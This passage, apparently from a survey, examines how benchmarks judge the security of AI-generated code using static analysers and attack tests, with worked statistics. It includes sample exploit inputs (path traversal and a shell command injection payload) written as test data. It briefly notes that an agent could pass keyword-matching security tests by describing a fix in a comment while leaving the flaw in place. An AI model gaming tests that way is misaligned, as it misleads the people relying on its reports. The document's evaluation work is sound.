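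Zhu and colleagues cite work by Hamlet and by Zweben and Gourlay, who doubted that the axioms were useful for comparing adequacy criteria, since most existing criteria satisfy them equally well. The three "anti" axioms also state only that troublesome programs exist, so researchers have to test applications to find out how often functions that pass their own tests combine into an insecure application.

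### One test for a whole class

A benchmark that uses one attack per weakness treats that attack as representative of the whole class of inputs that might exploit the weakness. Testers call this partition testing. In the strict sense, a partition puts every possible input in exactly one class.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One test per class is enough to clear a program only if the classes are homogeneous. Whether they are depends on the program, as three versions of the download function show:

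| Version | `../../../etc/passwd` | `....//....//....//etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Leaks | Safe | Leaks |
| Deletes `../` once | Safe | Leaks | Leaks |
| Works out the full path and checks the folder | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The standard attack catches code with no defence but can miss code with a partial filter, which could distort comparisons over time. If newer models more often write a partial filter where older ones wrote none, their pass rate on the standard attack will rise even though much of their code is still vulnerable.

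Dividing the class more finely helps. MITRE's catalogue does this for some weaknesses. For example, it lists the `....//` trick as CWE-34, under the general entry for path traversal. But a new program can always have a flaw that affects only some of the inputs in an existing class. Hamlet and Taylor compare fitting classes to known faults to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. They also prove that one successful test from each class is equivalent to a correctness proof if each class groups inputs with the same required output and the same actual output. But a tester can't tell in advance which of those classes contain any inputs. Showing that the classes with incorrect outputs are all empty requires a proof that the program is correct, which makes the tests redundant.

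To see how much partition testing achieves with realistic, imperfect classes, Hamlet and Taylor compared it with random testing. A random tester draws the same number of inputs from the program's ordinary use and ignores the classes. If the program fails on a share θ of these inputs, *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

With one test in each of *K* classes, whose failure rates are θ₁ to θ_K, the probability is

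1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_K)

Hamlet and Taylor varied a model from an earlier study by Duran and Ntafos, changing the number of input classes, their failure rates and how homogeneous they were. Partition testing was more effective, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. In Duran and Ntafos's case, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes. So one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails on fewer than about 1 in 25 inputs.

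That figure applies to ordinary use, but attackers don't choose their inputs at random. An attacker who knows which request to send can exploit a flaw that affects one request in a billion as easily as any other. Random testing is also a poor alternative for security, because randomly chosen file names would almost never contain `....//`.

The same paper has a strong argument for targeted attacks. Hamlet and Taylor also simulated programs whose failures were in "hidden" classes, which random inputs hardly ever reach. When one in ten inputs in the hidden classes caused a failure, partition testing found at least one failure with probability 0.88. When only one in a hundred did, the probability was still 0.18. Partition testing lost its advantage over random testing only when its chance of finding a failure had dropped to about 0.00025. Security flaws are often similar to these hidden failures,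 because normal users never trigger them but the right kind of odd input easily does.

The classes don't need to be very homogeneous for this purpose. In these simulations, making the failing classes less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. Looking where failures are likely matters more. Hamlet and Taylor recommend partition testing for finding faults, and consider it the only way to attack rare but catastrophic failures. They object to treating the absence of failures as grounds for confidence.

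Weakness classes overlap, so they are not a true partition. For example, the same malicious text might work against both a log file and a web page. Hamlet and Taylor argue that this matters little, because a tester can treat each overlap as a separate class. Later work was more favorable to partition testing. In 1997, Zhu and colleagues reported results in which it reached high confidence in a program's reliability more easily than random testing, though random testing might still be more cost-effective. These findings do not make a single path traversal attack representative of the others.

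### The pass rate as a ceiling

A passed test may prove little about one program, but if the checks raise no false alarms, the share of programs that pass them all is an upper limit on the share that are secure. This holds however many checks there are and whatever they look for, because every secure program passes every check. Running more checks on the same programs can't raise the limit, since a program that has failed one check stays failed.

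Suppose 80 of 100 programs pass the standard path traversal attack. Of those, 15 fail a second attack and another 10 fail a test for SQL injection, so the pass rate falls from 80% to 65% to 55%. Each figure is an upper bound on the share of secure programs, and the lowest is the most informative.

The argument depends on the absence of false alarms. To see what happens otherwise, let *s* be the share of programs that are secure, *m* the share that are insecure but pass, and *a* the share that are secure but get flagged. Then

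pass rate = *s* + *m* − *a*

The pass rate overstates security when missed insecure programs outnumber false alarms, and understates it when there are fewer of them. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are secure and the checker wrongly flags five of those. If it also misses 15 of the 40 insecure programs, the pass rate is 70%, ten points too high. If it misses only two, the pass rate is 57%, three points too low.

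Which case applies depends partly on what "secure" means. If it means free of the one weakness under test, a checker that raises many false alarms could easily make a model look worse than it is. If it means free of any exploitable flaw, then *m* includes every program that passes but has an exploitable flaw the checker did not look for. *a* also shrinks, because a program wrongly flagged for SQL injection is not a false alarm if it has another exploitable flaw. The ceiling is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about security in general than as a claim about one weakness.

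The argument also holds only if the set of programs stays the same. Veracode tests each weakness on its own tasks, so a longer list adds new programs as well as new checks. This is why adding weak cryptography to the list raises the average, while adding log injection lowers it.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. The best agent in LSCBench had a joint pass rate of 25%. If the tests never reject good code, at most a quarter of its answers both worked and were secure. With a pass rate of 95%, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Because pass rates are only upper limits, they don't establish a ranking either. If one model scores 73% and another 68%, the lower-scoring model may still have produced secure programs more often, because the checks may have missed fewer of its flaws.

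### Secrets and single runs

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a single run of a program was acceptable, which is impossible for some security requirements. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents a system as the set of all its possible runs. It distinguishes trace properties, which each run satisfies or violates by itself, from hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of runs.

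Access control is a trace property. It requires every operation to be within the rights of the user who requested it, so a single run in which an unauthorized user reads the account list proves a violation. The path traversal attacks above can also reveal a violation in a single run, as can many tests for leaked data, where the tester knows in advance which data must not appear.

Noninterference is a hyperproperty. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets not affect what other users can observe, so whether a run is acceptable depends on what would have happened without those actions.

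Suppose a password reset page should not disclose who has an account. A visitor enters alice@example.com and the page replies "Thank you, we have received your request." That reply is fine by itself, but if the page replies "Thank you, please check your inbox" whenever the address belongs to a user, anyone who knows both messages can find out whether Alice has an account. To detect this, a tester has to send the same request to two copies of the application that differ only in whether Alice is registered, and compare the replies. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* describes secrecy in these terms, as a comparison of the outputs that result from different values of a secret input.

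One way to automate the comparison is self-composition, which Clarkson and Schneider generalize from earlier work. The tester combines the program with a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. Both halves start with the same public values and possibly different secrets, and their public values must still match when they finish. This turns a requirement about two runs of the original program into one about a single run of the combined program. A benchmark can include such tests, but its designers have to plan for them, because the reset page will pass an ordinary attack test that examines one response at a time.

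Two runs are not always enough to show that a system reveals a whole secret. The system may split the secret into *k* parts, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run reveals at most one part, a tester may need *k* runs.

For other requirements, no finite number of runs can prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. A program that always outputs the secret bit breaks the rule. But a tester who sees the output match the secret twenty times in a row can't be certain which program is running, since the next output might not match. The tester would have good statistical grounds to suspect a violation, but proving it would require analyzing the program itself.

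## Static analysers as the judge

A static analyser checks code against rules that people wrote in advance, without running it. This means it could catch a flaw even if nobody had thought of the hostile input that exploits it. For example, it could flag a download function that only deletes `../` without testing it on `....//`. But it passes any program that matches none of its rules.

### How a rule reaches a verdict

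The function below, from a small made-up web application, uses the command-line program `whois` to look up who owns an internet domain:

```python
import subprocess
from flask import request

def lookup():
    domain = request.args["domain"]
    command = "whois " + domain
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True)
```

The setting `shell=True` makes Python pass the whole text to the operating system's command interpreter, which treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. This flaw, OS command injection (CWE-78), lets a visitor who enters `example.com; cat /etc/passwd` also see the server's list of user accounts.

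The simplest way to find such flaws is a pattern rule. Bandit, which handles only Python, and Semgrep, which handles many languages, rely mostly on these. A basic pattern rule for CWE-78 could work like this:

1. Parse the source code into a syntax tree, in which every function call and each of its arguments is a separate item.
2. Search the tree for calls to a `subprocess` function with the argument `shell=True`.
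3. Report CWE-78 and the line number for each match.

This rule ignores where `command` came from, whereas a data-flow rule traces it. CodeQL stores the program in a database and follows values from one function to another, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, explain. The rule's author supplies a list of sources, where untrusted data enters the program, a list of sinks, where it can do harm, and a list of sanitizers, which make it harmless. For the function above, the analysis goes as follows:

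1. `request.args` is a source, so the analyser marks the visitor's text as untrusted.
2. The text moves into `domain` and then, joined to `"whois "`, into `command`. The analyser marks both variables as untrusted too.
3. It checks for a sanitizer along the way, such as Python's `shlex.quote`, which puts quotation marks around the text so that the interpreter can't read it as a new command. There is none here.
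4. `command` reaches `subprocess.check_output` with `shell=True`, which is a sink, so the analyser reports the path from source to sink.

Four versions of the function show how the two rules differ:

| Version | Allows command injection | Pattern rule | Data-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shown | Yes | Flags | Flags |
| The domain goes through `shlex.quote` | No | Flags | Passes |
| The command is fixed text without user input | No | Flags | Passes |
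| The command goes to a library function that neither rule lists | Yes | Passes | Passes |

Tracing the data avoids two false alarms, but both rules miss the last version. In practice the tools overlap, since Semgrep has some data-flow rules and CodeQL can also search for patterns. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 analysers from the research literature and found that 169 used data-flow analysis and 40 used pattern matching.

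### Flaws that match no rule

An analyser's output looks the same whether the code is secure or the analyser has no rule for the flaw it contains. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools 81 Python tasks, each designed to provoke one of 12 weaknesses. CodeQL found no instance of six of the 12. It had no query for three of those six, so it could not have detected them in any program. The six also included SQL injection, for which CodeQL does have a query, so that clean result could mean either that the AI tools wrote safe database code or that the query missed the flaws. The researchers had GPT-4o check the code for all six weaknesses.

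Gaps like these are common. The analysers surveyed by Hermann and colleagues together detect 161 types of weakness, but the average analyser detects only 2.75. CodeQL covers far more, but its rules don't cover the whole CWE list and can be incomplete even for an entry they do cover, as Dai, Xu and Tao point out in *Poster*, a conference summary of their work on evaluating secure code generation.

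Peng and colleagues give an example of an incomplete rule. A program that redirects visitors should first check that the address belongs to an approved site. Programmers often test only whether the address starts with `https://example.com`, but `https://example.com.attacker.net` also passes that test. CodeQL's rule for this mistake looks for certain ways of comparing text, including Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure versions of the check, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure version. A rule that looks for particular ways of writing code has trouble with the many other ways of writing the same thing, and a language model can produce any of them.

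Missing checks are even harder for an analyser to detect, because there may be no suspicious line to match. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPLASH* that flaws in AI-written code typically consist of something absent. One of their examples is a function that hashes a password (scrambles it irreversibly before storing it) without a salt, a random value that makes equal passwords look different. A rule could at least search for the hashing call. But if a function deletes a booking without checking whose it is, every line may be fine by itself. To flag it, an analyser would have to be told which users may delete which bookings, which depends on the application.

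Sometimes the analyser can't process the code properly. CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark, includes 1,916 code samples that its own analyser had flagged. When Peng and colleagues ran the analyser on them again, it flagged only 562, because many were incomplete fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies. A benchmark that counts every unflagged program as secure will include programs the analyser couldn't process, unless it removes them first. Pearce and colleagues did this with programs that wouldn't compile.

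### Measuring recall on real vulnerabilities

Researchers have paid more attention to false alarms than to missed flaws, as Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) noted in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*. False alarms are easier to study because researchers can check whether each alert is wrong. To measure recall, they have to know about the flaws that produced no alert.

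Most developers of analysers don't measure recall. Of the 246 papers in the survey by Hermann and colleagues, 39 report it and 43 report precision. The evaluations in 182 papers include a demonstration that the tool finds some vulnerabilities, but this gives only a count. The developers usually chose the test programs themselves, and benchmarks made of whole projects most often contained five to nine. Only 11.8% of the papers report finding a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and 147 discuss no limitations.

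Synthetic test suites avoid the problem of unknown flaws because their developers insert the flaws deliberately. The best known is Juliet, a large set of short artificial programs within a NIST collection that 17 of the surveyed papers used. The OWASP Benchmark, which three papers used, is a similar suite for web applications. Recall is easy to calculate on these suites, but their programs are much simpler than real software, and an analyser's developers can tune its rules to them. High recall on such a suite shows that the rules detect textbook examples of flaws.

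NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI report* (2023) found that the tools' effectiveness varied significantly with the test cases, the class of bug and its complexity. The exercise, which ran from 2018 to 2023, combined real bugs from bug trackers and vulnerability records with bugs that the organisers had inserted.

The alternative is to start from known vulnerabilities. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), for example, tested analysers on 815 code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. The largest recent study of this type, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), has 20,000 cases, half vulnerable and half repaired, from 1,116 open-source C and C++ projects.

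Each case is a snapshot of a project, either before or after a security repair. The researchers considered only the files that the repair changed, and counted a case as flagged if an analyser reported at least one qualifying security finding anywhere in those files. A flagged vulnerable case therefore counts as a detection even if the alert has nothing to do with the known vulnerability, which makes recall look better than it is.

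| Analyser | Vulnerable cases flagged (recall) | Repaired cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 48.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| Infer 1.2, from 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

CodeQL's recall nearly tripled in five years, but the share of repaired cases it flagged rose just as fast. A tool that flagged cases at random would have a precision of about 50%, because half of the cases are vulnerable. Only Infer 1.2, a version of Meta's analyser, did clearly better than that, and it missed nine out of ten vulnerable cases. Semgrep's high recall came largely from one very general rule, which produced 63% of its findings.

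The 2024 release of CodeQL warned that a number might overflow in one line of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. The real repair made the program reject an empty length field in a request and left that line unchanged. CodeQL gave the same warning before and after the repair, so the scoring recorded one success and one false alarm, even though the warning was unrelated to the vulnerability.

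Tang and colleagues examined the cases behind the largest drops in score within single projects. Only six of the 39 CodeQL findings in those cases, and two of the 620 Infer findings, involved a line that the repair had changed. These were extreme cases, so the proportions may be higher in others.

The test is hard because a vulnerable file and its repaired version are nearly identical. Some of the "false alarms" may also be correct, since a repaired file can have other flaws. The code also comes from large C and C++ projects, many of them harder to analyse than a short Python function. But a benchmark for AI-written code needs an analyser to make a similar distinction, because secure and insecure answers to the same task may also differ by a line or two. An alert that appears on both doesn't show which one is insecure.

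### Analysers on AI-written code

Siddiq and Santos (2022) report the gap between CodeQL and manual inspection on Copilot's code in *SecurityEval Dataset*. They gave 130 Python tasks covering 75 weaknesses to Copilot and to InCoder, an open model. They counted an alert only if it matched the weakness the task was designed to provoke.

| Programs with the targeted weakness, out of 130 | CodeQL | Bandit | Manual inspection |
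|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 24 (18.46%) | 14 (10.77%) | 96 (73.84%) |
| InCoder | 20 (15.38%) | 12 (9.23%) | 88 (67.69%) |

If manual inspection was right, CodeQL found at most a quarter of Copilot's insecure programs and Bandit at most 15%. The tasks should have suited CodeQL, since Siddiq and Santos took 36 of them from examples in its documentation. But the inspectors were looking for one particular flaw in each program and may sometimes have reported it where it didn't exist.

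A year later, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reported much better figures for Meta's analyser, which has about 189 rules for 50 weaknesses in eight programming languages. The researchers labelled 50 model answers per language by hand and found that the analyser had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

The high recall has a lot to do with how the tasks were made. The analyser was run on open-source code, and the places it flagged were turned into prompts. Every task therefore started from a flaw the analyser had a rule for, and a model that repeated the flaw in a similar form would usually trigger that rule again. The recall is a fair estimate for these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how well the analyser detects weaknesses outside the 50, because the analyser could never have selected a task about them.

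Different analysers can also give the same code very different scores. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), the full study behind the poster by Dai, Xu and Tao, reports one comparison in which the security score was 99% with CodeQL, 75% with Bandit and 65% with an analyser called Bearer. CodeQL's scores were close to 100% for every model, so they are of little use for comparing models. No tool was consistently stricter than the others. Bandit, for example, missed some kinds of weak hashing that CodeQL or Bearer detected.

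Newer benchmarks with attack tests let researchers check analysers on thousands of generated programs. Rahman and colleagues ran Bandit, Semgrep and two analysers for C and C++ on 38,774 working programs, of which 14,495 failed a security test. The analysers reported a matching weakness in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. By these figures, about 43% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 37% of all working programs, so an alert was very weak evidence that a program was insecure.

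### One model, three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues compared Bandit and Semgrep with an independent security check on three Python benchmarks, chosen because analysers behave so differently on them.

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks based on the CWE Top 25, each with its own security tests. Many of its weaknesses have no pattern that an analyser could match.
- BaxBench attacks complete web backends. The researchers used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file.
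- RiskyPy has 73 tasks. Its makers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution, so it suits analysers by design. A language model judges whether the code is secure.

A program counted as flagged if either tool raised an alert on any subject above a set severity. The table shows the results for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, pooled over three runs. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Lunghi and colleagues published.

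| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 347 | 166 | 211 |
| Insecure by the benchmark's own check | 215 | 68 | 96 |
| Insecure and flagged | 9 | 22 | 90 |
| Secure but flagged | 3 | 35 | 99 |
| Recall | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |
| Precision | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Pass rate according to the analysers | 96.5% | 65.7% | 10.4% |
| Pass rate according to the benchmark's check | 38.0% | 59.0% | 54.5% |

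On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged 12 of 347 programs, or 3.5%. Nine of the 12 had failed a security test, so precision was 75%. But 215 programs (62%) had failed one, and the analysers missed 206 of them, so recall was only 4.2%. Anyone relying on the analysers would have reported that 96.5% of the code was secure, when only 38% passed the tests. Results were similar for the two other models, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with recall of 5.3% and 5.6%.

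RiskyPy shows the opposite error. The analysers caught 90 of 96 insecure programs but also flagged 99 of the 115 secure ones, so the pass rate was 10% instead of 55%. Across the three models, the analysers caught between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs, but between 39% and 52% of the programs they flagged were secure according to the judge. A rule may flag the function `eval`, which runs text as code, even where no user input can reach it.

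The number of false alarms on RiskyPy is uncertain because people also disagree about which of its programs are secure. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33. One judged 30 of the 50 secure and the other 17. The language model agreed with each engineer a little over 70% of the time. A stricter judge would have counted fewer false alarms, but hardly few enough to make a pass rate of 10% correct.

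On BaxBench the analysers' pass rate was only seven points too high, but this was luck. They missed 46 insecure programs and wrongly flagged 35 secure ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out. Secure programs were in fact slightly more likely to get an alert. The most frequent alert came from a Semgrep rule against servers that accept connections from any network address, which BaxBench's specification requires so that the tests can reach the server. (Models that receive such alerts while writing code may break it to satisfy the rule.)

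Lunghi and colleagues didn't test CodeQL, whose data-flow rules might have caught more on SecEvalPlus or raised fewer false alarms on RiskyPy. All three benchmarks are also in Python. Still, recall ranged from 4% to 94% with the same tools and model, so an analyser's recall on one benchmark can't be assumed to hold on another.

### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

Researchers who know how often a checker errs can try to correct the score. Medical screening has the same problem, since a test that misses some patients and flags some healthy people as ill gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978.

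Let *v* be the true share of insecure programs, *q* the share that the checker flags, *r* its recall, and *f* the share of secure programs that it flags by mistake. Every flagged program is either an insecure one that the checker caught or a secure one that it got wrong, so

*q* = *v* × *r* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

Solving for *v* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

*v* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a checker with a recall of 80% flags 5% of secure programs and 35% of all programs. The share of vulnerable programs is then *v* = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40. So 65% of the programs pass the check, but only 60% are secure.

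The formula works well if the checker flags insecure programs much more often than secure ones. If *r* and *f* are equal, the formula divides by zero, because an alert then carries no information. If they are close, small accidents have huge effects. On SecEvalPlus, *r* was 4.2% and *f* was 2.3% for DeepSeek's programs. With the 12 alerts that the analysers raised, the formula returns 62%, as it must, since *r* and *f* come from the same programs. But suppose someone used these two rates to correct the score of another set of 347 programs:

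| Programs flagged, out of 347 | Estimated share insecure |
|---|---|
| 7 | −13% |
| 8 | 2% |
| 12 | 62% |
| 13 | 77% |
| 15 | 107% |

One extra alert moves the estimate by 15 points, and three extra alerts push it above 100%. Uncertainty in the error rates makes the estimate even less reliable, because *f* depends on just three programs.

The correction also assumes that *r* and *f* are the same for the programs being scored as for the programs used to measure them. For Qwen2.5-72B on the same tasks, the analysers flagged 12 of 227 insecure programs and 3 of 53 secure ones, so *f* was slightly higher than *r*. Correcting DeepSeek's score with Qwen's *r* and *f* gives 589%. The 2026 release of CodeQL has the same problem in the study by Tang and colleagues.

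CyberSecEval is a better candidate, because the researchers measured the error rates on answers to its own tasks. They reported precision instead of *f*, but that is enough. The insecure programs that the checker caught make up a share *q* × precision of all programs, and also a share *v* × *r*, so

*v* = *q* × precision / *r*

CyberSecEval's analyser flagged insecure code in about 30% of the tests. Correcting for the analyser's 96% precision and 79% recall raises this to 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36%, so the average pass rate falls modestly, from 70% to 64%. This assumes that precision and recall were the same for every model and language, but precision tends to fall when insecure code is rarer. The correction also can't account for weaknesses that the hand-labellers weren't looking for, or show which of the passed programs are insecure.

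A researcher using the formula should therefore hand-label a random sample of programs from the same benchmark, ideally for each model. The sample must include programs that the analyser passed, because checking only the alerts gives precision but not recall. If the analyser flags secure and insecure programs about equally often, discarding its score is better than correcting it.

### Where analysers work well

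Analysers miss far fewer flaws when the tasks match their rules, as on CyberSecEval and RiskyPy. Researchers can ensure this by testing only weaknesses that the analyser covers. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used CodeQL to judge a main test of nine weaknesses, with 17 corresponding CodeQL rules. A program then shouldn't pass just because the analyser has no rule for the weakness, although the rules may still be incomplete.

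Better rules can also remove many false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined 500 false alarms in Java code. Common causes were code that never runs in production, such as tests and examples, and input checks that CodeQL hadn't recognised. Changes to the queries eliminated 409 of the 500. That figure somewhat overstates how well the changes would work on other code, since the researchers designed them around the same 500 alarms.

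A static analyser needs no running server, database or test inputs, so researchers can apply it to code from a project that they couldn't easily build. It costs almost nothing per program. With the version and rules fixed, it should also give the same result for the same program every time, whereas the two engineers who labelled RiskyPy's programs disagreed on a third of them. But Tang and colleagues cite an experiment with 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known vulnerabilities, in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 of them after a change of version.

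Repeatable verdicts could make analysers useful for comparing models even when the absolute scores are wrong. Siddiq and Santos suggested this use, and in their small study CodeQL, Bandit and manual inspection all found slightly fewer insecure programs from InCoder than from Copilot. For this to work, the analyser has to make similar errors on each model's code. The results of Lunghi and colleagues show that it may not:

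| Share of working programs | SecEvalPlus: insecure | SecEvalPlus: flagged | RiskyPy: insecure | RiskyPy: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 5.4% | 58.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 5.9% | 56.6% | 75.5% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed almost every vulnerability but still ranked the three models correctly, which could be chance given so few alerts. On RiskyPy, where their recall was highest, they ranked DeepSeek's model last, while the independent judge ranked it first.

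## Attacks run against the program as the judge

On SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, attack tests showed how many flaws the analysers had missed. An attack test runs the program, so its result depends on what the code does rather than how it is written. But someone has to think of each attack and decide which behaviour is forbidden.

### One scenario from start to finish

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, specified 28 small web backends. A model has to build each one in 14 web frameworks, spread over six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. One backend, FileSearch, lets users search a folder of files for a piece of text. Testing a model's version of it for two weaknesses could go like this:

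1. Start the server in a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer.
2. Send ordinary searches and check that the replies match the specification.
3. For path traversal, plant a file containing a random string outside the folder and ask the server to search there. If the string comes back, the server has leaked a file it should have protected.
4. For OS command injection, send a search text that contains a command, and check whether the command ran.

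Suppose the server hands the search to `grep`, a standard Linux program for finding text:

```python
subprocess.check_output(f'grep -rl "{text}" /data', shell=True)
```

The test sends this as the search text:

```
`printf '%s' 'k7Qx92' > /data/poc.txt`
```

The command interpreter runs anything between backticks first, so the server creates a file called `poc.txt` that contains `k7Qx92`. The test then checks for that file. If the server had passed the text to `grep` as a plain argument, `grep` would have searched for it and found nothing.

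This method rarely raises false alarms, because a secure server would not create a file containing a string the tester has just made up. An analyser can only report that a user's text seems to reach the command interpreter. BaxBench's tests also work mainly through web requests, though they can inspect the server's files, database and memory use. The same attack can therefore be used on all 14 frameworks, whereas an analyser needs different rules for different languages.

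But the security experts who wrote BaxBench's attacks tested FileSearch for path traversal and not for command injection, so a server with the line above could have passed. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) later added the command injection attack in *AutoBaxBuilder*, and the example is a simplified version of theirs. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) counts one to four security tests in each BaxBench scenario and 13 types of weakness across the whole benchmark.

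The ordinary searches in step 2 also matter for security, because no attack can succeed against a server that never starts. Wu and colleagues ran 762 candidate tasks for LSCBench without filling in the missing code. Eight of them wrongly passed, mostly because the service couldn't start. The researchers dropped the seven scenarios involved.

### A second set of attacks on the same programs

Writing a second set of attacks for the same programs can show what the first set misses. Von Arx and colleagues built a pipeline in which GPT-5 writes functional tests and attacks from a specification, and ran it on BaxBench's 28 scenarios. The pipeline kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. GPT-5 had no web access and its training data predated BaxBench, so it couldn't have copied the experts' attacks.

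When the researchers judged the same model-written solutions with both sets, the new attacks flagged more than twice as many as insecure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had a joint pass rate of 60% with the experts' tests and 44% with the new ones. But among 2,227 solutions that passed both sets of functional tests, the new attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks had caught.

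One of the researchers read all 71 new attacks and found only one that was unsound. In 11 of the 28 scenarios, the new attacks target the same weakness as the experts' attacks but test it more thoroughly, for example by trying more ways to exploit it. In the ImageTransfer scenario, users upload images and share links to them. The experts tested it for cross-site scripting by uploading an HTML file in place of an image. The new test also uploads two SVG images, which can contain scripts, and disguises one as a `.png` file. Only 7 of 121 working solutions withstood the new test.

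In six scenarios, the new set also covers weaknesses that the experts left out. The experts' tests for FileSearch didn't check for command injection, but this didn't affect the score because none of the 174 working solutions allowed it. In FrameExtract, 11 of 96 working solutions did.

Some of the extra failures are less serious than others. In three scenarios, 465 of 496 working solutions failed a test for improper input validation (CWE-20). That category covers any failure to check that an input has the properties needed for safe and correct processing, so a program can have this weakness without giving an attacker anything useful. Such tests may account for a good part of the doubling.

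In most of the 164 misses, GPT-5 had thought of the weakness. The pipeline failed to consider an attack in only 9% of them. In 74%, it proposed an attack but discarded it because the attack didn't reliably distinguish secure code from insecure code. The largest group of misses involved passwords that the server stored as plain text. The experts' tests look for these in the server's database, but GPT-5 never suggested checking there.

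The models ranked in the same order on both sets, so an incomplete set of attacks can still be useful for comparing models, though models with similar scores may change places. When the researchers rebuilt the tests using example solutions in Go instead of Python, Gemini 3 Pro's joint pass rate for the same programs rose from 43% to 52%, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 44% to 48%. Part of Gemini's gain came from the new functional tests, which more of its programs passed.

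Reviewers also disagree about when an attack test is thorough enough. Three of the researchers and a co-worker reviewed the tests for 12 randomly chosen scenarios, including 31 security tests. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a test was sound, but only 23% of the time on whether it covered its weakness well. On average, they judged 97% of the tests sound, from which von Arx and colleagues conclude that fixing unsound attacks could raise the joint pass rate by at most about three points. The increase could be larger, because one unsound test can fail every solution to its scenario.

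Time and money are becoming weaker reasons to test only a few attacks. Building a BaxBench scenario by hand took an expert about three hours. The pipeline needs about two hours of computing, less than $4 and 15 minutes of human checking.

### What a test observes

Some security tests run the program without checking whether any harm occurred, and some don't run it at all. Wu and colleagues compared what tests in different benchmarks check. They used individual tests as examples and did not rank the benchmarks. The table combines their examples with ways each kind of test could go wrong.

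| What the test checks | Example | Insecure code that could pass | Secure code that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A CWEval test creates real files, runs the program and checks which contents it returns | Code that leaks files only in response to a different request | Code that breaks a rule the task never stated |
| An error message | A SALLM test for file deletion expects a certain message but doesn't check that the protected file is still there | Code that deletes the file and then reports an error | Code that refuses in different words |
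| A call to a helper function | A SusVibes test for Django, a Python web framework, checks that the code calls a protective function | Code that calls the function but ignores its result | Code that provides the same protection in another way |
| Source text | Some tests in CVE-Factory, a collection of recreated vulnerabilities, search the source file for a keyword | Vulnerable code with the keyword in a comment | Code that repairs the flaw without the keyword |

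Checking for a helper call can be reasonable when the harm is hard to observe, as when a small difference in response time reveals whether an account exists. That reason doesn't apply to the file deletion test, which could check directly whether the file exists.

CVE-Factory supplied the publicly recorded vulnerabilities in LSCBench, but Wu and colleagues found its tests unfit for judging new code. Some searched the source for the text of an error message, some checked whether a package name appeared in a list of modules, and some never loaded the project. Adding a single comment line to the vulnerable program was enough to pass one test. An agent could pass such tests by describing the repair in a comment and leaving the vulnerability in place.

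This is why the researchers wrote their own tests for the 226 vulnerabilities they had selected from the collection. Each new attack reaches the program as a real one would, such as through a web request or a command, and the result depends on what the program then does. The functional tests use the same entry point, so a program can't pass by disabling the feature under attack. A test that can't run counts as a failure.

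The researchers also ran the security tests on a decoy, made by pasting every line that the official repair adds into the vulnerable code as comments. The decoy behaves exactly like the vulnerable program, so if it passed, the tests were matching text, and the researchers dropped the task.

### Tests for the return of a known flaw

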